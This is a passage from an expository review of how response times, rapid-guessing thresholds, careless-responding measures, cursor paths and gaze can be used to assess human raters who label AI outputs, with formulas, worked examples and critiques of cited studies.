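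Both assumptions held up well on the accountancy exam. The order of questions varied between candidates, so researchers could separate changes in pace from changes in content. Candidates were slightly slower at the start, by at most 1.3 seconds on average, when a typical question took about a minute. Departures from conditional independence amounted to an average shift of 0.47 seconds. But candidates in a professional exam have strong reasons to keep trying, and raters on a long shift are less likely to keep a steady pace. Abdulmumin and colleagues' students, for example, sped up from one batch to the next. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, 2024) describes an extension by Fox and Marianti that lets speed change during a test.

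Other datasets show clear conditional dependence. Bolsinova and Molenaar cite several, and find in their own educational test that for most items the relationship isn't even a straight line. In simplified form, their quadratic model is

$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi(a\theta + k_0 + k_1 z + k_2 z^2).$$

If $k_1$ is positive, unusually slow answers are more often right, and if it is negative, unusually quick ones are. The squared term allows accuracy to fall at both extremes. For example, a person with $\theta=0$ answering an item with $k_0=1$, $k_1=0$ and $k_2=-0.25$ is right 84% of the time at their normal pace, but only 50% of the time when they are two deviations too quick or too slow. A model with only a straight-line effect could miss this pattern completely, because the drops in accuracy on either side cancel out. Bolsinova and Molenaar point out that the pattern could arise if some people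 guess quickly while others use a slow method that leads to errors.

Huang (2026), in *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed*, assumes that people switch between a faster and a slower mode from item to item, and that each mode has its own time demand and difficulty. Fast answers are better on some items and slow answers on others. In simulations where this was true, the ordinary hierarchical model estimated people's speed noticeably less accurately, but its estimates of ability suffered little.

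Huang's model put only about 81–83% of individual answers in the correct mode, even though it had generated the data itself. That error rate is too high for accepting or rejecting single judgments. When the data came from the ordinary model, which has no switching, the standard criteria for choosing between models still selected a switching model in more than 40% of runs. A better fit for the switching model is therefore weak evidence that raters switch.

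Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Quadratic Bifactor Hierarchical Model for Jointly Modelling the Nonlinear Relationship*, instead add a third trait, a person's general tendency to trade speed for accuracy, and let it have curved effects on both. Their model fitted the answers of 1,527 students to ten mathematics questions from the 2012 PISA survey better than the standard model. The results suggest that accuracy peaks at a moderate pace. Guo, He and colleagues call this finding preliminary and note that a better fit doesn't establish what the students were thinking.

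### More time helps on hard tasks but not on routine ones

Whether a slow answer is a good sign seems to depend on the kind of work. Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues analysed the German field test of PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (2014). The 1,020 participants, aged 16 to 65, did reading and problem-solving tasks on a computer. A typical problem was to find information on the web that met several criteria.

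In problem solving, people who spent longer on a task were more likely to succeed, and the effect was larger for harder tasks and less skilled people. In reading, people who took longer were more likely to fail, especially on easy tasks and among skilled readers. Goldhammer and colleagues attribute this to the difference between automatic and controlled thinking. Skilled readers recognise words and follow sentences without effort, so a long time on an easy text suggests that something has gone wrong. Solving an unfamiliar problem takes deliberate steps, and people who skip them tend to fail.

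Later work mostly supports this pattern:

- *Automatic for the kids* describes a study of PIAAC's main survey and another of 2,000 Finnish youths, which both found that more time went with better problem solving.
- Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, gave three reasoning tests and a science test to applicants to German medical schools. Quicker answers were generally more accurate, but the relationship reversed for hard items and weaker test takers. It was very similar across ten subsamples of applicants and only moderately similar across the four tests.

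The second study discarded about 40% of its 4,527 participants because, on at least one test, they averaged under six seconds an item or got nothing right. Many had probably just clicked through. Including them would have made quick answers look much less accurate, so the result describes people who were trying. Krämer and colleagues also cite an analysis of 29 datasets in which response time was generally a weak predictor of accuracy.

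Goldhammer's method doesn't separate a person's usual speed from their departures from it. A negative effect in reading could arise partly because good readers are fast, rather than because their slower answers are worse. However, Krämer and colleagues describe two studies that used residual times and found a similar influence of difficulty. One study used a high-stakes arithmetic test, in which extra time helped overall, but less on easy items and for able people.

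Judging AI output includes routine work, such as noticing that an answer is in the wrong language, and problem solving, such as checking whether a program handles every case. A rule that rewards slow judgments might select better code reviews but worse simple labels, so a developer would have to estimate the effect separately for each type of item.

### Measuring raters without an answer key

The time equation applies to raters unchanged, because it doesn't require known correct answers. A developer can use every judgment to estimate the raters' speeds and the items' time demands, provided that different raters share enough items. Without this overlap, the developer can't tell a slow rater from one who was given long texts.

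The accuracy equation requires right answers, which most preference data lack. Researchers have applied the hierarchical model to a personality questionnaire, but there $\theta$ measured a trait, neurosis, rather than a skill. If the same equation were fitted to preferences, $\theta$ might measure a taste for long answers. For $\theta$ to measure ability, the developer must anchor it to something outside the rater's own opinion.

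Gold items, whose correct answers are known, are the best way to measure skill separately from speed, but easy ones measure it poorly. Ignoring guessing, the information an item gives about a rater's ability is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the rater's probability of answering correctly. If raters get the gold items right 95% of the time, the developer needs about five times as many to measure ability as precisely as with items they get right half the time. Items that nearly everyone gets right can identify the worst raters but can't rank the rest.

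The alternative is to count a judgment as right if it matches what most raters said. $\theta$ then measures how typical a rater is, and a careful person with unusual values gets a low score. With few raters, scores are also inflated because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. If three raters flip coins between two labels, each matches the majority 75% of the time. Comparing each rater only with the others removes this inflation.

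### Timing expert scorers

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong*, adjusts response times in a simpler way. In this study for the education nonprofit Khan Academy, three experts each made the same 2,100 decisions about whether a student's conversation with a chatbot showed that the student understood a point in mathematics. Burleigh mainly wanted to find out when a small language model should pass such a decision to a larger one, and used the experts' times to measure how difficult each decision was.

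The raw times had a median of 4.1 seconds and a maximum of over 24 hours, and the experts' individual medians ran from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. Burleigh processed them in three steps:

1. Cap each expert's times at that expert's own 95th percentile, to limit the effect of breaks.
2. Standardise the times within each expert, by subtracting the expert's mean and dividing by the expert's standard deviation.
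3. Take the median of the three standardised times for each decision.

The experts disagreed on 213 decisions, about 10%. These took longer than the unanimous ones by 0.93 standard deviations. If the times are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen split decision would take longer than a randomly chosen unanimous one about three times in four. The correlation between time and disagreement was 0.32. The small language models' reported confidence was also lower on decisions that took the experts longer, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.43.

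This is good evidence that adjusted times can pick out difficult items, but not that slow experts or slow judgments were worse. The answer key was the majority vote, which is least reliable on split decisions, and Burleigh kept only scoring criteria on which the experts agreed well. The adjustment also does not remove the time an item demands. Burleigh warns that longer conversations might take experts longer and lower a model's confidence without being more ambiguous, and the hierarchical model's $\beta$ would also include this effect of length. Separating length from ambiguity would require comparing conversations of similar length.

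Burleigh's adjustment and the hierarchical model both compare a rater's response times with that rater's usual speed, so neither can detect someone who rushes every item. A rater who answers every 60-second item in 6 seconds gets a very high speed estimate, and each answer then has a residual near zero. Detecting that rater requires a threshold based on the shortest time in which anyone could read the item.

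## Can short response times identify raters who are not trying?

Educational testers often see people click through a test without trying, especially when the result has no consequences for them. Testers call an answer a rapid guess if it came too quickly for the person to have read and considered the question. Wise (2017), in *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, describes this as momentarily choosing not to be measured, and argues that such answers shouldn't count towards a score. Because people can guess on one question and try on the next, testers check each answer for rapid guessing before they judge a person's overall effort.

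Reported rates of rapid guessing in large surveys of students' skills range from under 1% to nearly 20% of answers (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026, *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing*). Rapid guesses are typically more common on difficult questions and among less able people.

### From a threshold to a score

The usual method sets a time threshold $T_j$ for each item $j$. If person $i$ takes time $t_{ij}$, the answer gets an effort indicator $F_{ij}$, which is 1 if $t_{ij} \ge T_j$ and 0 otherwise. Wise and Kong (2005) averaged this indicator over the $J$ items a person answered to get the response-time-effort index:

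$$\text{RTE}_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} F_{ij}.$$

A rater who rushes 20 of 100 items has an index of 0.8. Researchers often class people as disengaged if their index is 0.9 or below, because earlier work suggests that ability estimates become considerably distorted once rapid guesses exceed 10% of answers.

The effort-moderated model of Wise and DeMars (2006) corrects the score itself. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models*, give it as

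$$P_{ij}(\text{right}) = F_{ij}\left[c_j + \frac{1-c_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}\right] + (1-F_{ij})\,\frac{1}{h_j}.$$

The bracketed term is the hierarchical model's accuracy equation, with $c$ as the probability of guessing right. It applies when the person took long enough to respond. Otherwise, the chance of being right is one divided by the number of options, $h$, regardless of the person's ability.

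A person's estimated ability is the value of $\theta$ that makes all their answers together most probable. Each rapid guess multiplies that probability by the same constant for every value of $\theta$, so it can't affect which value is chosen. The model therefore gives the same estimate as deleting the rapid guesses would.

Suppose a rater judges 100 gold items with two options each. The rater gets 72 of 80 right at an ordinary pace and 10 of 20 right when rushing. The raw score is 82%, and counting all the rushed answers as wrong would lower it to 72%. Deleting the rushed answers gives 90%, which describes the rater's accuracy when trying, but the raw 82% better describes the labels the developer received.

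Deletion leaves fewer answers to estimate from, and Liu and colleagues report that the method fails when more than about 80% of a person's answers are rapid guesses. Deletion also assumes that rapid guesses occur at random. That assumption fails if raters mostly rush the long or difficult pairs, and deleting their rushed judgments would then leave too few of those pairs in the dataset. Even so, in simulations by Welling and colleagues, deleting individual answers corrected comparisons between groups better than using each person's effort index as a background variable.

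The model's assumption that guesses are spread evenly over the options is also doubtful. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, cite a four-option test in which rapid guessers favoured the middle two options. They were right 33% of the time when the correct answer was B and 14% when it was D. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer would likewise bias the data towards whatever the interface shows on the left, unless the developer randomises the positions.

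### Where should the threshold go?

| Method | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same number of seconds for every item | Ignores differences in length |
| 10% of mean time | A tenth of the average time on the item | Falls when many people rush |
| Visual inspection | The dip between a peak of very fast answers and a peak of slower ones | Many items don't show two peaks |
| Accuracy by time | The time beyond which answers beat chance | Needs known right answers |
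| Mixture model | The dip between two overlapping curves fitted to the times | Needs many answers per item |

The 10% rule, which Wise and Ma proposed in 2012, is simple but very lenient for long texts. A pair of chatbot answers that takes 90 seconds to read would get a threshold of 9 seconds, so a rater who read a tenth of the text would pass. The rule also becomes more lenient as more raters stop trying. If 60% of raters answered after 5 seconds and the rest after 90, the mean would be 39 seconds and the threshold 3.9, so the rule would flag nobody.

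Accuracy by time has a firmer basis, because it checks whether fast answers contain any information. The cumulative-proportion method calculates the share of right answers among all those given up to each response time, and sets the threshold where that share departs from chance. In the original validation sample, the thresholds ranged from 2 to 31 seconds, so a single fixed limit would have been wrong for many items. However, the method doesn't work for matters of opinion, because they have no right answers.

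A mixture model can be used without knowing the correct answers. It treats the response times for an item as a blend of two bell curves on a logarithmic scale, one for guesses and one for genuine attempts. But Holopainen and colleagues simulated 500 or 2,500 answers per item. A developer with only a handful of answers per item would have to pool pairs of similar length or set the response-time threshold from the word count.

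### How often do thresholds misclassify answers?

With real data, researchers rarely know which answers were guesses. In *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* (2025), Holopainen and colleagues looked for an independent standard for a test with yes-or-no questions. In a separate task, they measured each student's choice reaction time, which is roughly how long it takes to press the correct key in response to a simple signal. Nobody can read and answer a question faster than that, so they used it to decide which answers were truly rapid guesses.

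Nine threshold methods misclassified between 8.0% and 9.6% of answers from Finnish speakers, and between 8.7% and 16.4% of answers from speakers of other languages. Most errors were missed guesses rather than false alarms. These rates are hard to judge without knowing how many answers were guesses. Guesses average about 10% of answers in low-stakes tests, and at that rate a rule that flagged no answers would misclassify only about 10%. The standard used to check the methods was also incomplete, since it probably identified only completely thoughtless guesses. A student who glanced at a question, saw that it was hard and then guessed would have counted as trying.

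The 2026 study by Holopainen and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the data, so they knew which answers were guesses. They ran 4,680 combinations of conditions, 100 times each. In some, guessers answered without thinking, typically after 0.09 seconds. In others, they glanced at the item first and typically took 0.67 seconds. Genuine attempts typically took 1.8 seconds. The table gives errors as a percentage of all answers when 10% were rapid guesses.

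| Method | Thoughtless: missed | Thoughtless: false alarms | Glanced first: missed | Glanced first: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible threshold | 1.3 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Mixture model, dip between the curves | 1.7 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Mixture model, errors balanced | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy by time | 2.6 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

The first mixture model was the most reliable overall and produced almost no false positives, but it missed two thirds of the guessers when they glanced at the item before answering. The best possible threshold did little better, so choosing the threshold more cleverly wouldn't solve the problem. The balanced version caught more of these guessers, but 45% of the answers it flagged were genuine.

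The simulation may exaggerate the number of misses. Its guessing times varied so widely that a quarter of the guesses made after a glance took longer than a typical genuine attempt. Holopainen and colleagues concede that such slow answers might be better described as partial engagement. The simulated times are also much shorter than those for judging long AI outputs, so any time cutoffs would not apply to that task, even if the general pattern does.

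Holopainen and colleagues recommend a six-step procedure that combines a mixture model with the cumulative-proportion method. After the 2025 study, they had suggested starting with the mixture model and using cumulative proportions only if it failed. The cumulative-proportion method needs care because it set a threshold in 13.6% of the simulations that contained no rapid guesses, whereas the mixture models did so in fewer than 0.1%. Most of its false thresholds were for items of medium or high difficulty, on which people who are trying may do little better than chance.

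### People who try for part of the time

Questionnaire researchers call the same problem careless responding. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) induced carelessness so that they knew who was careless. In two experiments, conscripts watched a five-minute video of a man presenting himself as a candidate for non-commissioned officer and then rated his personality on 60 items. Some were told to answer carefully, and others to finish as quickly as possible without getting caught, either throughout or only in the last third. In two further experiments, online workers described their own personalities twice. Everyone was asked to answer carefully the first time, and the careless groups were asked to put little effort into all or part of the second. A fifth experiment failed because its instructions didn't change people's behaviour as intended.

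The researchers measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen careless set of answers looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the range across the four successful experiments.

| Measure | Careless throughout | Careless in the last third |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per item | 0.85–0.92 | No better than chance to 0.69 |
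| Consistency between related items | 0.84–0.93 | 0.77–0.86 |
| Trap questions | 0.76–0.98 | 0.62–0.89 |

Average time was good at finding people who never tried but poor at finding those who stopped trying, because a late change of pace is averaged with the earlier responses. If a careful person takes 6 seconds per item and drops to 2 seconds for the last third, the overall average is 4.7 seconds, which is well within the range of people who are simply quick.

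Goldammer and colleagues advise caution with averages of raw times and suggest that times for single items, or times standardised within each person, might work better. Their figures for online workers may overstate how well response time detects careless answering, because they compared a first and a second attempt at the same questionnaire, and people tend to answer familiar questions faster even when they are careful.

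The consistency measure splits the items for each trait into random halves and checks whether a person's scores on the two halves agree. It remained more effective because careless answers to related questions contradict each other even when they make up only a third of the answers. The trap questions were either absurd statements, such as "I have never used a computer", or instructions to choose a particular option. Three absurd statements detected partly careless conscripts poorly, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.66, while eight reached 0.89 among the online workers.

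Combining measures improved detection. In the first experiment, with the false-alarm rate at 5%, all the useful indirect measures combined caught 69% of the partly careless people, compared with 35% for the trap questions. In the third successful experiment, the combination identified every careless set of answers, but the researchers seem to have tested it on the same data they used to fit it, which makes such results look better than they are.

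Raters of AI output rarely answer 60 related questions about one thing, so developers can't use the consistency measure directly. Developers can still avoid averaging response times over a whole shift. A rater who worked carefully in the morning and clicked through tasks in the afternoon may have an ordinary daily average, but the afternoon's times will show the change.

### Paid labelling online

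Researchers on crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of people do small paid tasks online, tried to use more than total response time. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) introduced task fingerprinting, which logs clicks, key presses and other browser events and looks for patterns that distinguish good workers from bad ones. In *MmmTurkey*, Dang, Hutson and Lease (2016) built on this idea with an open-source tool that logs mouse movements, clicks and switches between browser tabs. A tab switch can show that a worker spent part of a long response time on something else.

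A record of a worker's behaviour can be interpreted only against a standard of good work. Kazai and Zitouni (2016) used trained professional judges as that standard. According to Dang and colleagues, the judges and ordinary workers did the same three tasks while software recorded 160 features of their behaviour, such as the pauses between particular events and the number of times they resized the window. A classifier then used the judges' behaviour to help pick out poor workers. The judges worked on an in-house platform and the workers on a commercial one, so some of the differences in behaviour may reflect the software or the screen rather than the care people took. Good workers may also have habits that none of the judges share.

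*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which stronger external rewards, such as pay, led to faster work, while greater interest in the task led to better work. It also cites a much simpler predictor than a fingerprint. Ratings of a worker's first five tasks, given by the person who commissioned them, predicted the quality of that worker's work in the long run.

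The study of Setswana tweets by Abdulmumin and colleagues gives reason not to treat speed as a general measure of quality. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the times were almost identical whether all three students agreed on a tweet, two agreed or none did.

This doesn't contradict the research on rapid guessing. At the reading pace de Langis and colleagues recorded, a 15-word tweet takes about 5 seconds, so the students typically took long enough to read a tweet before labeling it. They were also native speakers, and were paid by the hour, which gave them less reason to rush than being paid per item. When all the answers allow time for reading, small differences in speed may be weak evidence of quality. And because the study measured agreement, it can't show whether the quick labels were less accurate.

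Abdulmumin and colleagues also counted how many times in a row each student gave the same label, as a sign of labeling without thinking. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clearest for two of the three students. But a random sequence with the dataset's overall mix of labels would have runs averaging about 1.6 labels, so the later runs are barely longer than chance would produce. A different mix of tweets in the later batches could explain the increase. In the questionnaire experiments, the longest run of identical answers was among the weakest measures of carelessness.

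### Asking the same question twice

Repeating an item tests whether the rater has a stable view to report, which response times can't show. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

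The researchers sorted these contradictions by apparent cause. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference, as with the stock greeting that one person scored three different ways. Another 14 involved content that a reasonable person could see in two ways, such as a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, which one rater scored 87 and then 54. Only four looked like confusion or careless reading, including a reply that repeated the user's prompt and received a 47 and a 1. The sorting relied on the researchers' reading of the content, and a careless rater could also have produced the scores for the greeting. But if the sorting is roughly right, most of the contradictions came from people who may have spent an ordinary amount of time on the item.

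PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, includes prompts that are worded differently but mean the same thing. When the same person rated two such prompts, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. These comparisons come from only three pairs of prompts, so the rate could be quite different for other content. The paper's broader inconsistency figure of 36% is less useful because it includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful and the scores should differ.

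Repeating questions to check a rater's consistency takes many extra judgments when each question has only two options, because someone who guesses will give the same answer twice half the time. Careful raters aren't very consistent either. If honest raters typically repeat their answer 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a developer would need around 44 repeated pairs per rater to catch 80% of pure guessers while wrongly flagging 5% of honest raters. The developer should also swap the positions of the two options in each repeat, since a rater who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. A time threshold needs no extra judgments and can flag a single answer.

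### Why a short time is better evidence than an ordinary one

The simulation by Holopainen and colleagues implies that, when 10% of answers are rapid guesses and the guessers glance first, the more reliable mixture model flags 34 of 1,000 answers. Of those 34, 33 are guesses, so a flag raises the probability that an answer was a guess from 10% to about 97%. Of the 966 answers that pass, 67 are guesses, so passing lowers the probability only to about 7%.

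Passing is stronger evidence of effort when the guessers are thoughtless, because far fewer of them pass, and the probability then falls to about 2%. But raters of long AI outputs can do poor work in many ways that take longer than a thoughtless click. They can read only the first paragraph of each answer, skim for tone, or leave the page open while doing something else. Raters who know about the threshold can also wait before answering.

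A flag for responding too fast is strong evidence that a rater is not trying only if the threshold is truly too short for the task. A fifth of a second is clearly too short to give a label, since young adults take about half a second on average to make even a simple choice between keys. It is harder to show that 4 seconds is too short to choose between two chatbot answers, because a rater needs only enough time to find a sufficient reason for choosing, which may not require reading everything.

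Gold items offer a partial test. A developer can pool the answers given to them in under, say, 5 seconds and count how many are right. With two options and 100 such answers, pure guessing would usually produce between 40 and 60 correct ones. If 85 are correct, the fast raters are not just guessing, and deleting their work would throw away good labels. But success on clear cases doesn't show that equally fast answers to difficult pairs are any good.

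## What do cursor movements, gaze and reading patterns add?

A response time of 90 seconds could mean 90 seconds of reading, or ten seconds of reading and an 80-second phone call. A cursor or gaze record can often show which happened, because it covers the whole interval between seeing an item and answering. Psychologists have mostly studied the shape of the hand's movement towards an answer, looking for signs that the person was also drawn to the alternative. Researchers who study raters of AI output have been more interested in what raters read, in what order, and how often they go back to earlier text.

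### How mouse-tracking works

Most mouse-tracking research follows the design of *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors* (Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich, 2005), which studied how people recognise spoken words. Forty-two students clicked a box at the bottom of a screen, and two pictures appeared in the upper corners. Half a second later a recorded voice named one of them, and the student clicked on it. The computer logged the cursor's position about 36 times a second, or 30 to 60 times per trial. The two names began alike in some trials, such as "candle" and "candy", and differently in others, such as "candle" and "jacket".

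In trials where students clicked the correct picture, they took 1.81 seconds on average and moved the cursor 30.4 cm when the two names began alike, compared with 1.72 seconds and 26.7 cm when they did not. The cursor also stayed midway between the pictures for longer when the names were similar, and was reliably closer to the correct one only after 76% of the movement, compared with 43% for dissimilar names. Spivey and colleagues concluded that the first syllable partly activates both words, and that each word pulls the hand towards its picture until the rest of the sound identifies the correct one. Later researchers applied this interpretation to other decisions, and treat a bend in the cursor's path towards the rejected option as a sign of conflict.

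There are two common measures of the bend, and MouseTracker, a free program that Freeman and Ambady released in 2010, calculates both. Draw a straight line from the cursor's starting point to its end point. The maximum deviation is the greatest distance between the path and this line. The area under the curve is the area between the path and the line, with any part that bulges away from the rejected option counted as negative. (It is unrelated to the area under the curve that measures how well a test detects careless people.) If the cursor starts at $(0,0)$ and ends at $(X,Y)$, a point $(x,y)$ on its path lies at a distance from the line of

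$$d = \frac{|xY - yX|}{\sqrt{X^2+Y^2}}.$$

Suppose the button for answer A is 12 cm to the left of the start and 16 cm above it, so the direct route is 20 cm long. A rater who moves straight up for 10 cm and then directly to the button has a maximum deviation of 6 cm and an area of 60 cm². Another rater, who first goes halfway to the button for answer B, in the opposite corner, and then crosses to A, has a maximum deviation of 9.6 cm and an area of 96 cm².

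### Why a curved path is hard to interpret

Schoemann, O'Hora and colleagues (2020) reviewed 167 mouse-tracking experiments in *Using mouse cursor tracking to investigate online cognition*. They describe inferring a mental state from a cursor movement as a reverse inference. Conflict may well bend the cursor's path, but other things might too, so a bent path doesn't prove conflict.

Screen layout can also affect cursor paths. *Lost to translation* describes a task in which people judge whether a digit is smaller or larger than 5, and the digit appears near one of the two answer buttons. People tend to start moving towards the digit's side, although its position is irrelevant, and correct themselves once they have taken in the number. A warning next to one answer on a labelling page could bend raters' paths in the same way without making the raters any less sure.

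The cursor can also drift towards something a person needs but would never choose. Lins and Schöner (2019), in *Computer mouse tracking reveals motor signatures in a cognitive task*, showed people 12 coloured items and asked them to move the cursor to, for example, "the blue item to the left of the red one". Paths bent towards other blue items, which were possible answers, and also towards red items, which people needed only to find the right blue one. A rater's cursor might similarly drift towards the prompt while they check an answer against it.

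Even the original result has a rival explanation. Van der Wel, Eder and colleagues (2009) reproduced the curves in *Trajectories emerging from discrete versus continuous processing models in phonological competitor tasks*, using a simulation where the listener settles on one word at a time. The simulated hand starts towards the wrong picture and blends that movement into a second one towards the right picture. Spivey, Dale and colleagues replied in *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?*, but the simulation still shows that a smooth curve could come from a quick decision that the person immediately reversed, as well as from gradual doubt.

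Cursor paths also depend on when the experiment lets people start moving. In 60% of the experiments that Schoemann and colleagues could classify, people could start whenever they liked. In 31% they had to start within a time limit, and in 8% the item appeared only once the cursor was already moving. People who can wait may make up their minds first and then go straight to the answer, in which case the path doesn't show how they decided. Schoemann and colleagues pooled four studies that compared start rules and found more straight paths and less consistent movement when people could wait. In one of those studies, which tested choices between smaller immediate and larger delayed rewards, letting people wait also disturbed the effect the researchers were looking for.

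Cursor speed can also matter, because a fast cursor crosses the screen with a flick of the wrist and leaves little time for corrections. Only 17% of the experiments reported it, and fewer than 2% reported all eight design features the review looked for. An online labelling project would have even less control over cursor speed, because raters use different mice.

Averages can hide what people actually did. If a rater goes straight to the answer in five trials and deviates by 9.6 cm in another five, the average is 4.8 cm, which looks like mild hesitation throughout. Spivey and colleagues anticipated this problem and checked whether their curves fell into two groups. They used the bimodality coefficient, which for large samples is approximately

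$$b = \frac{s^2+1}{k+3},$$

where $s$ is the skewness of the distribution and $k$ is its excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are compared with a normal distribution. A perfectly flat distribution scores 0.555, and researchers usually take anything higher as a sign of two groups. The trials with similar names scored 0.381 and the others 0.366.

This check is fairly insensitive. If half the trials came from one bell curve and half from another with the same spread, the curves would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations apart to pass 0.555, even though two separate peaks appear when they are just over 2 apart. But Spivey and colleagues also compared the shapes of their two distributions and found no difference, which is better evidence that a few dramatic reversals didn't produce their result. That finding doesn't hold for every task. Schoemann and colleagues sorted the paths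 from the four pooled studies into types, including straight lines, curves and changes of mind, and found that the mix depended on the start rule. People also differ in how often they produce each type, so a high average may reflect how a rater tends to move the cursor more than it reflects doubt.

Cursor measures suit decisions that take a second or two, when the hand moves while the person is still deciding. A rater who spends 90 seconds reading two answers has usually decided before reaching for the button, so the final movement will be straight even if the decision was difficult. Curvature might be more informative for quick approvals, if the interface returns the cursor to the same place before each request. Lie-detection researchers have also used it mainly with short questions. A record of reading is more promising for long texts.

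### What raters read, skip and go back to

De Langis and colleagues recruited 300 people online and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and rate ten pairs of answers. Raters used the cursor to uncover blurred text, and a word counted as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. The researchers discarded stops of more than four seconds because they were probably distractions. They counted a return to the prompt or an answer as re-reading if it lasted at least a second.

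Raters re-read something in 54% of judgments. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of judgments and to the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, perhaps as a final check. The answers' similarity in meaning did not affect how often raters re-read.

Raters tended to skip the ends of answers. They skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer on average and 16 of the chosen one. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people often recognise the worse answer partway through and stop reading it.

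Some of these habits were related to whether raters agreed with one another:

| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between prompt and answers | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Share of words covered | 58% | 57% |
| Overlap in the words they dwelt on (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the last two weren't. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed. Looping, or going back and forth between the two answers, occurred in 18% of judgments and was more common among raters who disagreed. Anyone who loops also re-reads, so the link between re-reading and agreement must come from raters who went back without looping. This may be because going back once is a way of checking, while going back and forth is a sign of indecision.

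However, all these relationships are very weak. With about 3,000 judgments, the reported test results correspond to correlations of only about 0.06 between agreement and either re-reading or looping. If we picked one agreeing and one disagreeing pair of raters at random, the disagreeing pair would have read more slowly only about 53% of the time. The statistical tests also treated every comparison as independent, although each rater made ten judgments and each item had three raters, so the evidence is probably weaker than the significance levels suggest. De Langis and colleagues propose flagging raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure, but with relationships this weak, most flags on single judgments would be close to guesses.

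Looping, like slow reading, may also reflect the difficulty of the pair more than the rater. One way to check would be to test whether, on pairs that split the three raters two to one, the dissenting rater looped more than the other two, since all three would have judged the same pair.

De Langis and colleagues describe re-reading as associated with higher-quality labels, but they had no gold items and measured only agreement. Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters who covered less of the text agreed about as often as the rest, which they take as a sign that skimming need not harm the labels. But agreement is a poor substitute for quality here, because three raters who all stop before the last paragraph can agree perfectly and all miss a serious error in it. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that raters may overlook relevant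 information in this way, and suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of each answer.

### Gaze and confidence

Eye-tracking records what people look at without blurring the screen. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they judged answers to 360 prompts, and found that they read preferred and rejected answers differently. Participants saw the two answers one after the other, so the data contain little about how people compare answers side by side.

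Papadopoulos and colleagues studied side-by-side comparisons of AI-generated images. In each trial, a participant saw a prompt and two images, chose one with an arrow key, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The 30 participants made 1,800 choices, taking an average of 11 seconds each. The researchers had removed pairs with severe defects from the public datasets they used, so most choices depended on subtle differences.

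In the last second before the key press, people's gaze shifted towards the image they were about to choose, and when they pressed the key they were looking at it about 80% of the time. This shift, which psychologists call the gaze cascade, was much the same at every level of confidence, so it can't be used to measure doubt.

The frequency of switching between the images was more useful. People switched 0.38 times a second when they reported low confidence, 0.34 when they reported medium and 0.31 when they reported high. Over 11 seconds, this is a difference of less than one switch between low and high confidence. The researchers then combined low and medium into one category and tried to predict whether a participant would report high confidence:

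| Information used | Accuracy | Chance of ranking a high-confidence choice above another |
|---|---|---|
| Number of switches between images | 66.1% | 70% |
| All gaze measures | 62.4% | 67% |
| Response time | 58.1% | 66% |
| Always guessing "not high" | 55.0% | 50% |

Switching is eight percentage points more accurate than response time, but accuracy depends on the model's cutoff between "high" and "not high". The gap is only four points in the last column, which doesn't depend on that cutoff. Response time therefore orders the choices nearly as well as gaze does, without an eye tracker. The result for switching may also be slightly inflated, because Papadopoulos and colleagues chose it as the best of their single measures using the same data that produced the 66.1%.

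These predictions concern the confidence people reported, not whether they chose well. If the model predicted high confidence for a rater who was confidently wrong, that prediction would count as a success. If the aim is to learn raters' stated confidence, asking them takes one more key press. Gaze could be more useful for raters whose stated confidence carries no information, such as the participant who almost always reported high confidence. But the researchers had to leave that person out of the prediction because their reported confidence barely varied, so we can't tell from this study whether gaze would have helped.

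### Predicting preferences from mouse and webcam

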